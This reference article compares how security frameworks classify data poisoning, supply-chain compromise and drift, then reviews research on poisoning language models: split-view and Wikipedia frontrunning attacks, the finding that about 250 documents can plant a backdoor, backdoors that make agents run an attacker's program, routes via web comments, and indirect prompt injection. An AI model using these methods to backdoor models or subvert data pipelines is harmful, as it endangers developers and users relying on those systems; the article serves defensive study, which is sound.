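*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, August 2026) divides the lifecycle wherever there is a material change in who could attack (the threat actors), what they could get at (the exposed artifacts) or how they could get at it (the access model). Most lifecycle models instead follow the order in which engineers work. The resulting model has 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application.

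Batzolis and colleagues use two steps in training a language model as their worked example. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of instructions and good responses, and the people who compile the pairs could poison them. In alignment, evaluators rank the model's responses, and developers use the rankings to train a second model that scores behaviour. The evaluators could corrupt the rankings. Other frameworks often merge the two steps, but Batzolis and colleagues separate them because different people could tamper with different data, so the defences also differ.

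The same reasoning separates two of the malware company's cases by the artifact involved, which is labels in one and code in the other. False labels would enter in the data layer, at the stage where people annotate files. The tampered software package belongs to the distribution layer, which has a separate stage for updates because they spread automatically through channels users already trust, often without manual review.

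The threat actors are less help. Batzolis and colleagues put data poisoners and supply-chain attackers in the same class, external adversaries who have no legitimate access and work through indirect channels such as scraped public data or a compromised dependency. Insiders such as annotators form another class, and intermediaries such as the operators of model-sharing platforms a third. A false label could come from any of them. ("No legitimate access" does not contradict the "No" that Siva Kumar and colleagues give poisoning, since a person can lack privileges without breaking any rule.)

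None of the 32 stages is devoted to drift. It appears only in "observability and drift detection", one of twelve operational functions that support the whole lifecycle. This follows from how the authors draw boundaries, because ordinary drift involves no threat actor and exposes no artifact. They built the model from earlier literature and describe their principle as a guiding heuristic, so other analysts might draw the boundaries differently.

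The object changed is a strong criterion by itself. Data poisoning changes the training data, model poisoning changes the parameters, and the tampered package changes the company's software. A new malware family changes only the files that arrive, not anything the company owns. This is also true of hostile drift, so the company can distinguish it from poisoning without knowing anyone's motives. But the criterion can't distinguish the careless analyst from the attacker, because both change the same labels. It also can't isolate supply-chain compromise, because a supplier can deliver any of these objects damaged.

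### The malware detector in twelve cells

Combining origin, intent and time gives twelve kinds of event. The grid below is this reference's own analysis. Each cell gives one example and every label whose definition the example meets. "Malicious" means aimed at the detector, and "deployment" means the day the first version goes into service. "Supply chain" includes harm from a supplier's honest mistakes.

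| Origin and intent | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, malicious | An attacker gets falsely labelled malware into the feed before the first download. *Two labels: supply chain, poisoning* | Intruders at the provider relabel malware in the thirteenth release. *Two labels: supply chain, poisoning* |
| Supplier, accidental | A careless analyst at the provider mislabels four files. *One label: supply chain* | A supplier's update changes how its software counts system calls, so live files score lower. *Two labels: supply chain, drift* |
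| Operator, malicious | An employee falsifies labels in the company's own database. *One label: poisoning* | An employee raises the finished detector's threshold by hand. *No label* |
| Operator, accidental | A faulty script deletes half of the malware files. *No label* | The company starts using the detector on phones, whose files look different. *One label: drift* |
| Outside world, malicious | Malware writers send samples with a decoy feature to traps that the company runs itself. *One label: poisoning* | Malware writers cut their programs to two suspicious calls. *One label: drift* |
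| Outside world, accidental | A new malware family appears after data collection but before launch. *No label* | Ordinary office programs begin to make more suspicious calls. *One label: drift* |

Three cells have two labels, six have one and three have none. The cells with two labels are all in the supplier rows, because an event from a supplier gets one label for its origin and a second if it also poisons the training data or shifts the live data.

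Events outside the three categories can still cause harm. The employee who raises the threshold does the same damage as the attacker with the false labels, but this is model poisoning because the employee changes a parameter. Deleting the malware files could badly weaken the detector, but it fits no category because no supplier was involved, the deletion was accidental, and the live data had not changed. The new malware family counts as drift only from launch day, when the detector begins to receive it.

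These counts depend on the examples. If the employee had falsified labels before a monthly retraining instead of changing the threshold, that cell would move from no label to poisoning. If the company retrained on the files that malware writers had trimmed to mislead it, the malware writers' cell would gain a second label, and a third if those files also came through a supplier. The counts also depend on how "supply-chain compromise" is defined. Many security staff would say that "compromise" implies an attacker, in which case the careless analyst's cell would be empty and the counting update would be labelled only as drift.

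### Which criterion does the most work?

In the grid, the most useful criterion is which object changed. It is enough to identify drift, because live inputs change in all four drift cells and in no others. Identifying poisoning also requires intent, because training data change in six cells, of which four are poisoning and two are accidents. Supply-chain compromise can be identified by origin alone.

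Intent is an alternative criterion. Siva Kumar and colleagues build their whole catalogue on it, and it is one of the three causal factors in the MIT repository. But malicious intent does not identify a single category, since four of the six malicious cells in the grid are poisoning, one is drift and one has no label. An operator is also likely to learn the intent last, if ever, whereas comparing the training data, parameters and software with earlier copies will often show what changed. The object criterion fails when a system retrains on its own live inputs, as in the 2006 analysis. The same files are then live inputs first and training data later, so only intent separates poisoning from drift.

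No single criterion can produce all three categories, because the categories overlap and a criterion usually gives each event only one answer. The falsely labelled files in the feed, for example, count as both data poisoning and supply-chain compromise. An incident form with separate fields for the route, the object and the intent could record them easily, but a form with a single category field would force whoever filled it in to leave something out.

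## How do other frameworks divide the same risks?

The falsely labelled files in the malware feed are poisoned data, but they also came from a supplier, so a framework could classify them under either risk. Some frameworks treat data poisoning as a type of supply-chain risk. Others list the two as separate entries that overlap or refer to each other, or place them in different branches with no connection. Frameworks also differ on drift, such as when a detector misses a new malware family although nobody tampered with its data. Many have no entry for it.

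### Poisoning as part of the supply chain

Australia issued guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the copy of the revised text from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), includes poisoning in the supply chain. The 2025 data guidance, which NSA and the Australian, New Zealand and British agencies also worked on, has separate headings for poisoning and the supply chain.

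The chain has five parts: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. For data and models, NCSC-NZ and its partners name individual risks and map each one, where they can, to codes in the NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues. Those codes belong to larger groups:

| Part of the chain | Risk | NIST groups that contain its codes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Low-quality or biased data | None |
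| Data | Data poisoning | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| Data | Exposure of training data | Privacy |
| Models | Malicious code in a packaged model file | Supply chain |
| Models | Model poisoning | Availability, integrity, supply chain |
| Models | Malware hidden in a model's parameters or metadata | Supply chain |
| Models | Evasion | Integrity |

Only three of the seven risks have a code from NIST's supply-chain group, and data poisoning is not one of them. The agencies use "supply chain" more broadly than NIST does. They include a risk if a buyer or developer can take precautions against it before deployment, even if the attack comes later. For example, attackers extract training data mainly from models in use, but a developer can remove names from the data beforehand. The data part also covers data that an organisation collects itself, so an employee's false labels would fall under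 it, as they do under the supply-chain heading of the 2025 guidance.

The entry for low-quality data covers inaccurate labels caused by poor collection, such as those of the careless analyst at the feed provider. The agencies write "None (not an intentional attack)" in place of a NIST code. They separate the analyst from the attacker by intent, but they put both in the same part of the supply chain, and some of their defences work against both. One such defence, which the 2025 guidance also recommends, is to compare several models. If one model's answers differ from the rest, its data may be poisoned or merely poor, and the developers should investigate either way.

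The guidance has no entry for drift but mentions it in a section on performance testing, which *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the March 2026 changes, lists among the additions. The agencies say that unexpected test results can indicate "model poisoning or drift" and that the risk of "model drift" is higher in models that keep learning. They do not define the term, but it seems to mean a change in the model's behaviour rather than in its inputs, since NSA and its partners recommended retraining in 2025 as a remedy for data drift. The two positions are compatible, because retraining can keep a model current but can also teach it a worse rule. The agencies add that a comparison with old data is invalid if someone has poisoned the old data too.

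Cisco, a US maker of network equipment, also classes poisoning as a supply-chain threat. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 types of supply-chain threat in four groups. Training data poisoning and label tampering are in the group for manipulated models, along with changes to a model's parameters. That group covers only intentional changes, so the list, unlike the 2026 guidance, does not cover the careless analyst. The tampered download package from the earlier example would go in another group, for compromised software dependencies and distribution channels.

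### Sorting attacks by what the attacker wants and can do

Vassilev and colleagues start from the attacker instead of the component. They first separate predictive AI, such as the malware detector, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each type they classify an attack along four dimensions:

- *Stage of learning*: whether the attack happens during training or after deployment.
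- *Goal*: an attacker may want to violate the system's integrity or its availability, much as in the 2006 scheme of Barreno and colleagues, or to extract confidential information (a privacy compromise). Generative AI has a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system.
- *Capability*: an attacker on predictive AI may control training data, the model, the files it receives in use, or its source code, or may only be able to send it queries. A further distinction is whether an attacker who controls training samples also controls their labels.
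- *Knowledge*: a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between.

The attacker who submits mislabelled malware to the feed acts at the training stage, aims for an integrity violation, and controls some training files and their labels. If the attacker knows nothing about how the detector works, the attack is black-box. The malware writers who cut their programs down to two suspicious calls also aim for an integrity violation, but they act after deployment and control only the files that the detector receives. The taxonomy therefore classifies hostile drift as evasion.

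The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no category for a new malware family that nobody aimed at the detector. The malware arrives after deployment, so its stage is clear, but nobody is attacking the detector, so there is no attacker's goal, capability or knowledge to record. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. They write that design and implementation flaws can cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an adversary, but their taxonomy covers only attacks.

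The taxonomy also excludes ordinary cyberattacks, which older taxonomies cover, so it includes only part of supply-chain compromise. It would apply if the intruders who replaced the provider's download software then altered the detector's parameters, but not if they only copied the malware company's files.

Drift does appear in their text as an opportunity for attackers. Industrial plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant because the monitored signals drift over time. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors, so the detector learns to accept them and later misses real attacks. The taxonomy has an entry for the poisoning in this example but none for the drift that made retraining necessary.

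### Two answers within one taxonomy

NIST's index of attacks groups them by the attacker's goal, with an additional group for supply-chain attacks. Because that group is defined by the attack's route, the same attack can belong to it and to another group. Model poisoning, for example, has three codes, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. Data poisoning has no code in the supply-chain group, for either predictive or generative AI.

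The text on predictive AI matches the index. Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning without placing it in the supply chain, and their passage on supply chains covers models and model components. Their example, the Dropout Attack, exploits dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a neural network at each step. An attacker who manipulates the source of that randomness can make the finished model less accurate on chosen classes without changing the training data.

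The text on generative AI does not match the index. Its section on supply-chain attacks covers data poisoning and then model poisoning. Data poisoning is included mostly because of the scale of the training data. The section cites an estimate that training a model with 520 billion parameters efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Developers therefore gather data from a wide range of sources they do not control. Later steps of training may also depend on many outside people who write examples of good answers or rate the model's responses, and any of them could submit poisoned data.

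In generative AI, different organisations also tend to collect the data, train the model and build the application, so almost any poisoned file will have come from someone else. But the malware company in the example buys its feed too, so generative and predictive AI differ here only in degree. Vassilev and colleagues note that their discussion of supply-chain risks to generative models applies to predictive models as well.

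The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues appears to be current. NIST's page for it lists no successor, and an OECD directory entry updated in May 2026 had the same edition. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of the index, to be corrected in a later revision, so the index is a weaker guide than the text to where Vassilev and colleagues think data poisoning belongs.

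### Poisoning and supply-chain compromise as steps in one attack

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, does not require a choice between categories. It consists of tactics, which are an attacker's aims at particular points in an attack, and techniques for achieving them. One technique, *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, is to gain initial access to a system through its hardware, data, data annotations, software or model. The 2026 guidance maps its text as a whole to this technique.

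MITRE treats data poisoning as a separate technique from supply-chain compromise, but the two overlap. According to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, the poisoned data can enter through a supply-chain compromise, or the attacker can poison the data after getting into the system some other way. Supply-chain compromise also has a sub-technique named *Data*, which covers poisoned datasets, datasets that contain ordinary malware, and private datasets whose labels an attacker changes at an outside labelling service.

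The two techniques also serve different tactics. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists poisoning under persistence (keeping a foothold in a system) and resource development (preparing what an attack will need). A third MITRE technique, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, connects the two. The attacker poisons a dataset and publishes it, and a victim may then take it in through the supply chain. An analyst can therefore record one attack as a sequence of techniques, each with its own code, without having to choose between poisoning and supply-chain compromise.

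ATLAS treats models in the same way. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* describes an attacker who uploads a poisoned model to a public registry, where it can reach victims through the supply chain. But MITRE uses "model poisoning" more broadly than NIST's taxonomy, which keeps it separate from data poisoning. In MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, an attacker can change the model's parameters directly or train the model on poisoned data, so data poisoning is one way to poison a model.

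Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, observes that ATLAS concentrates on malicious intent and largely excludes failures without an adversary, such as data drift. The ATLAS entry closest to drift is the technique in PromptRiskDB's *Erode AI Model Integrity*. An attacker feeds a model hostile inputs that degrade its performance, so that the victim gradually loses confidence in it and wastes time and money on repairs. An operator might see the same slow decline as in drift, but ATLAS includes the technique because an attacker causes the decline on purpose. Another ATLAS entry, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, recommends cleaning training data to avoid "adversarial model drift", which also assumes an attacker.

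Cisco's main list of threats has stricter categories. Chang and colleagues assign each of its 40 techniques to just one of 19 attacker objectives. They put training data poisoning under "feedback loop manipulation" and corrupted third-party data under "sabotage". "Supply chain compromise" is a separate objective, with techniques such as planting backdoors and distributing malicious software packages. The mislabelled malware files would fit the first two objectives and, judging by its name, the third. The same report's list of supply-chain threats also includes training data poisoning. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several objectives, and they intend the supply-chain list to map back to the main one, so the double placement is not an outright contradiction. But two analysts using different lists could file the same event differently.

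The Cisco report also compares its own framework on seven dimensions, including supply chain and lifecycle coverage, with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, the lists of leading risks from the software-security group OWASP, and industry guidelines. Cisco rates its own framework "Yes" on all seven. Drift is not one of the dimensions, and Cisco's list has no entry for it. According to the report's summaries, OWASP's list for language-model applications includes supply-chain vulnerabilities as a separate risk, and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes data poisoning and model tampering among its risks. Neither summary mentions drift, though both are short and secondhand.

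### Schemes with an entry for drift

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for scoring the risks of AI systems, based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. It sorts the failures into 29 groups and the groups into seven domains. "Training data poisoning" (31 incidents) is in the domain for inputs and data, while "supply chain / pretrained model injection" (15) and "deployment drift" (13) are both in the domain for infrastructure and lifecycle. Another group, "label manipulation / noisy labels", combines deliberate and accidental errors, so it would include both an attacker's false labels and a careless analyst's.

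Drift fits into CORTEX because of how the score works. Its first layer combines a failure's likelihood L and its impact I, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

U(L, I) = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

The constant k sets how steeply the score rises. The formula requires values for how often a failure happens and how much harm it does, and drift has both. It requires no information about an attacker. Later layers adjust the score for circumstances such as public exposure and missing safeguards. One adjustment, for a system's technical instability, includes drift as a component. Drift can therefore be a risk of its own and also raise the score of another risk.

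The likelihood is based on how often a type of incident appears in the database, which probably understates it for drift. Only nine of the 29 groups have fewer recorded incidents than drift. Huwyler found few cases of drift in the same database and attributes this to underreporting, because such failures often stay internal. With k set to 0.1 for illustration and an impact of 4, raising the likelihood from 2 to 5 raises the score from 0.55 to 0.86.

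There are other reasons to be cautious about the counts. Muhammad and colleagues say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the groups, but the numbers in their table add up to 624. Their cross-references to other catalogues are also doubtful. The table gives training data poisoning and deployment drift the same AI Vulnerability Database code, AV-041. Its ATLAS column has codes such as T1565, whereas ATLAS codes look like AML.T0020. CORTEX, a preprint, shows that a risk scheme can include drift, but its figures are weak evidence of how common drift or poisoning is.

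Huwyler's taxonomy comes closest to the division in the 2025 data guidance, with poisoning, drift and supply chain as three of its nine domains. Huwyler designed it to help organisations estimate financial losses and set aside reserves. Drift matters for that purpose because it costs money whether or not anyone intended it. It also needs a different kind of estimate, since drift reduces accuracy continuously while an attack is usually a separate event.

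The three domains overlap in their details. Poisoning includes "tainted open-source models" and "poisoned ML libraries", and supply chain includes "compromised pre-trained model" and "compromised annotation tools". A backdoored model that a developer downloads from a public site fits both. Drift includes "upstream data changes", which would cover a supplier's unannounced switch from miles to kilometres.

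Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents from May to November 2025 and reports that every one fitted a domain. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chain for 7. The other six domains, including poisoning and drift, accounted for the remaining nine. The result supports the claim that the taxonomy has a place for most reported incidents. It does little to show whether the domains for poisoning, drift and supply chain exclude one another, because few of the incidents fell into those domains and an incident that fitted two domains would still count as a success.

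### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What its entries describe | Data poisoning and the supply chain | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, 2025 | Risks to data | Beside, with some poisoning inside | Its own heading |
| NCSC-NZ and partners, 2026 | Risks to each component | Inside | No entry; tests may reveal it |
| Vassilev and colleagues, predictive AI | Attacks, mainly by goal | Apart | No entry |
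| Vassilev and colleagues, generative AI | Attacks, mainly by goal | Inside in the text, apart in the index | No entry |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Steps in an attack | Beside, with cross-references | No entry, except for decline that an attacker causes |
| Chang and colleagues, main list | Attackers' objectives | Apart | No entry |
| Chang and colleagues, supply-chain list | Threats to models and their components | Inside | No entry |
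| Muhammad and colleagues, CORTEX | Failures to score | Apart | Its own group, in the same domain as supply chain |
| Huwyler | Sources of financial loss | Beside, with overlaps | Its own domain |

Where a framework places poisoning depends mostly on what its entries describe. Frameworks organized by system component put poisoning inside the supply chain, because data are one of the components. Frameworks organized by the attacker's goal have no reason to do so, since an attacker can want the same wrong verdicts whether the data came from a supplier or from the company's own database. Two frameworks can therefore classify the same event differently even when their accounts of what happened agree.

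A document about supply chains will naturally cover every risk that matters to them, so including data poisoning doesn't imply that all poisoning comes from suppliers, and NCSC-NZ and its partners don't claim that it does. The placement in NIST's section on generative AI is more informative, because NIST was writing about attacks in general and still chose the supply chain as the heading for data poisoning.

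The frameworks also differ on what counts as poisoning. Many language-model applications look up documents while answering a question. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in such a document, which the model processes as a command. NCSC-NZ and its partners describe this as one use of poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a separate attack, because the attacker controls what the model reads in use and does not need to alter its training data. Chang and colleagues include "knowledge base poisoning" under training data poisoning, although an application may consult a knowledge base without training on it. Two organisations could therefore report different numbers of poisoning incidents even if they agreed on which category poisoning belongs to.

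### Do only risk frameworks include drift?

A plausible hypothesis is that catalogues of attacks leave out drift, while frameworks for managing risk include it. Most of the table fits this. NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and Cisco's two lists are mainly about attacks and have no entry for ordinary drift. CORTEX and Huwyler's taxonomy, which are tools for estimating risk, both have one. The pattern is partly true by definition, since drift without an attacker can't be an attack.

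A framework's name does not reliably show whether it covers drift, however. Huwyler calls his scheme a "threat taxonomy" but includes drift. The 2025 data guidance from security agencies gives drift one of its three headings. The 2019 Microsoft and Harvard catalogue lists attacks, but it also has a second list for unintentional failures, which includes distributional shift.

The 2026 supply-chain guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners is an exception of the opposite kind. It is about managing risk and includes accidents, as its entry for low-quality data shows, but it leaves out drift. This is probably because its subject is what an organisation takes in to build and run its system. A new malware family reaches the detector on customers' computers, so better vetting of suppliers would not have kept it out.

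A more accurate rule is that a framework tends to include drift if its entries do not require an attacker and it covers the system's performance in use as well as its components. NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS fail the first condition, and the 2026 guidance mostly fails the second. The 2025 data guidance, the 2019 catalogue, CORTEX and Huwyler's taxonomy meet both. The sample is small, and CORTEX is in the table because it includes drift, so the rule is only a reasonable guess about other frameworks.

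Cisco's framework does not fit the rule. Chang and colleagues claim to cover the whole lifecycle, and their main list includes hallucinations, false statements that a model can produce without any attacker. By both conditions, the framework should include drift, but it does not. This may be because they define safety failures as 25 kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech, disinformation and unauthorised medical advice. A malware detector that passes a new virus as harmless has made an error, but it has not produced any of this content. Nobody attacked the detector either, so its failure fits neither the security half of the framework nor the safety half.

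## When is data poisoning also a supply-chain compromise?

Data poisoning is also a supply-chain compromise when the poisoned data reach a developer through an outside source, such as a data vendor, a public dataset or a website. This is the normal case for large language models. Frameworks differ on whether one category belongs inside the other, but the attacks researchers have studied show fairly clearly when the two overlap and when they don't.

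### Replacing what a dataset points to

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get altered data into a training set. It studies ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, each paired with a caption or a name. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after the curator made the list. Curators distribute lists because storing billions of other people's images is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems.

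Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between when a dataset lists a web address and when someone downloads the content. An attacker buys a listed domain after it expires and changes what the address delivers. The list does not change, so the new image is paired with the old caption.

To find out how much of each dataset was exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain from two data centres in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the datasets for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images. New datasets were also exposed, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M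 on the day it came out, because its curators had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had already lapsed.

The researchers also bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the images. They answered every request with a "not found" message, so they poisoned nothing, but they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect on a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image classifier on it. The attack made the classifier mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

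The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method maliciously. They searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and found only a reseller showing advertisements.

Split-view poisoning is clearly both data poisoning and a supply-chain compromise. An attacker changes training images to change a model, and the developer gets those images through a list it relies on. No supplier has to be at fault, since Carlini and colleagues assumed that the maintainers of the datasets and download tools are honest.

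### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning depends on good timing, because Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes in most cases. They then estimated what share of false edits would survive:

share poisoned = average over all articles of (edit made in time: 1 or 0) × (1 − probability that an editor reverses it before the snapshot)

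A malicious edit made too late has no effect, while one made too early gives editors more time to revert it. With the best timing, an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents. For the other languages examined, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The 6.5% is an estimate, since the researchers made no edits. They say that Wikipedia would probably block an attacker long before that point, and that they chose the best timing with hindsight. But they also used cautious figures for the timing and the reversals, and assumed the attacker would make only one attempt per article.

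### What the curators changed

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets published a SHA-256 cryptographic hash for each image. These datasets were Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool, and using that option prevents split-view poisoning.

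Publishing hashes did not become standard practice. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had none. Hashes also don't help if nobody checks them. Two older collections of faces had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them.

For Wikipedia, they proposed visiting articles in random order and waiting before finalising the snapshot, the two remedies that NSA and its partners later recommended. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, random order would keep about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles safe from a randomly timed edit. Waiting a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

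### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. If so, an attacker would need to plant twenty times as many documents when a developer trains on twenty times as much text. In 2023 it was therefore reasonable to think that size protected the largest models.

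The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

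The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and write normally otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

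The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned text, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest model's share.

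Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This seems to contradict the malware detector result, where eight correctly labelled files were enough to outweigh four mislabelled ones. The results probably differ because the detector has only one threshold, which clean and poisoned files both affect. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so clean documents give the model little evidence against what it learns from the poisoned ones. Outnumbering bad data with good, as NSA and its partners suggest, should therefore work better against false labels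 than against backdoors.

### Why the count matters to a data buyer

Suppose a developer buys 100 million documents and has inspectors read a random sample. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a share that earlier research on language models had assumed, 100,000 of the documents would be poisoned. A sample of 3,000 would then contain at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the attacker needs only 250 documents, the same sample has less than a 1% chance of containing one, and the inspectors would have to read about 1.2 million documents to get back to 95%. If the developer bought twice as many documents, a sample of 3,000 would still be enough in the 0.1% case, but the 250-document case would require about 2.4 million. These figures assume that an inspector can recognise a poisoned document, which is optimistic.

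A contract that guarantees a percentage of clean documents can also fail to prevent poisoning. A vendor who guarantees that 99.99% of 100 million documents are clean could still deliver 10,000 poisoned ones, forty times as many as the experiment needed. Buying from more vendors doesn't reduce the risk either, because each one is another place where somebody could insert 250 documents. The buyer therefore has to ask about the least secure source rather than the average one.

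English Wikipedia has more than six million articles. Even if blocks and edit limits reduced the estimated 6.5% a thousandfold, an attacker would still get about 400 altered articles into a snapshot.

### How far does the result reach?

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive post-training, the later training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

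*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that 250 is a fixed threshold. The study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a backdoor in how it uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer "Michael" in German. One small model needed about 50,000 examples to learn it from poisoned data alone, and 15,000 were not enough however long it trained. When researchers mixed only 1,500 poisoned examples with clean ones, the backdoor's highest success rate in each run was between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data eventually weakened the effect. Clean data can therefore help an attacker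 up to a point. Experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) suggest that a model's sensitivity to poisoning also varies with its size and how far its training has progressed.

Two other studies tested whether poisoning survives later training and reached different answers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean training to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, and the planted behaviour was to fetch and run a program from an attacker's server. Each agent had 32 attempts at every test task. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of the tasks, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. A rarer trigger was much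 less effective, at 10.5% for the largest model.

In this experiment, about 100 million tokens were poisoned, roughly 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. The trigger still sometimes worked on the largest model when only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned, but Hu and colleagues tested each of the lower rates only once.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with model size. The team planted a preference for one company over a competitor, then gave the models clean instruction training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two results may be compatible, because the planted behaviours differ. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, which later training can adjust, while a backdoor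 stays inactive during that training unless the trigger appears. Neither team tested this explanation, and all of these models are much smaller than leading commercial ones.

### Getting 250 documents into the training data

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned documents into the training data at all, rather than inserting an exact number of them. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer. Getting a page included is a supply-chain problem.

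Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for one open route, public comments under web pages. They broke it into three steps and multiplied the probabilities:

- The page has a comment section: 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on.
- The comment is still there after software has extracted the text from the page: 71.9%.
- The page passes the developer's filters: 5.5%.

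The product is 0.13%, which is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters Graf and colleagues used. At this rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider within reach of automated commenting. They simulated the comments in saved copies of pages and posted nothing. The same method ruled out online advertisements as a route. Their text almost never reaches training data because it does not appear in the part of the page that crawlers save.

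As with split-view poisoning, the attacker doesn't break into any system. The site accepts comments, the archive copies the page correctly, and the developer's filters work as designed. The attack is a supply-chain compromise only in the broad sense that the harm comes through sources the developer depends on. Someone who reserves "compromise" for a breached supplier would call it only poisoning.

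### Poisoning without a supplier

An insider can poison data without any supplier's involvement, like the employee who falsifies labels in the malware company's own database. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) list insiders with access to data stores and model versions as a separate type of attacker from those who tamper with outside components. They also suggest different defences against insiders, such as splitting sensitive duties between several people and keeping audit logs.

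Contractors are a borderline case. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. A contractor who writes bad examples on purpose is doing technically the same thing as the dishonest employee, but the contractor's firm is a supplier, so the poisoning is also a supply-chain compromise.

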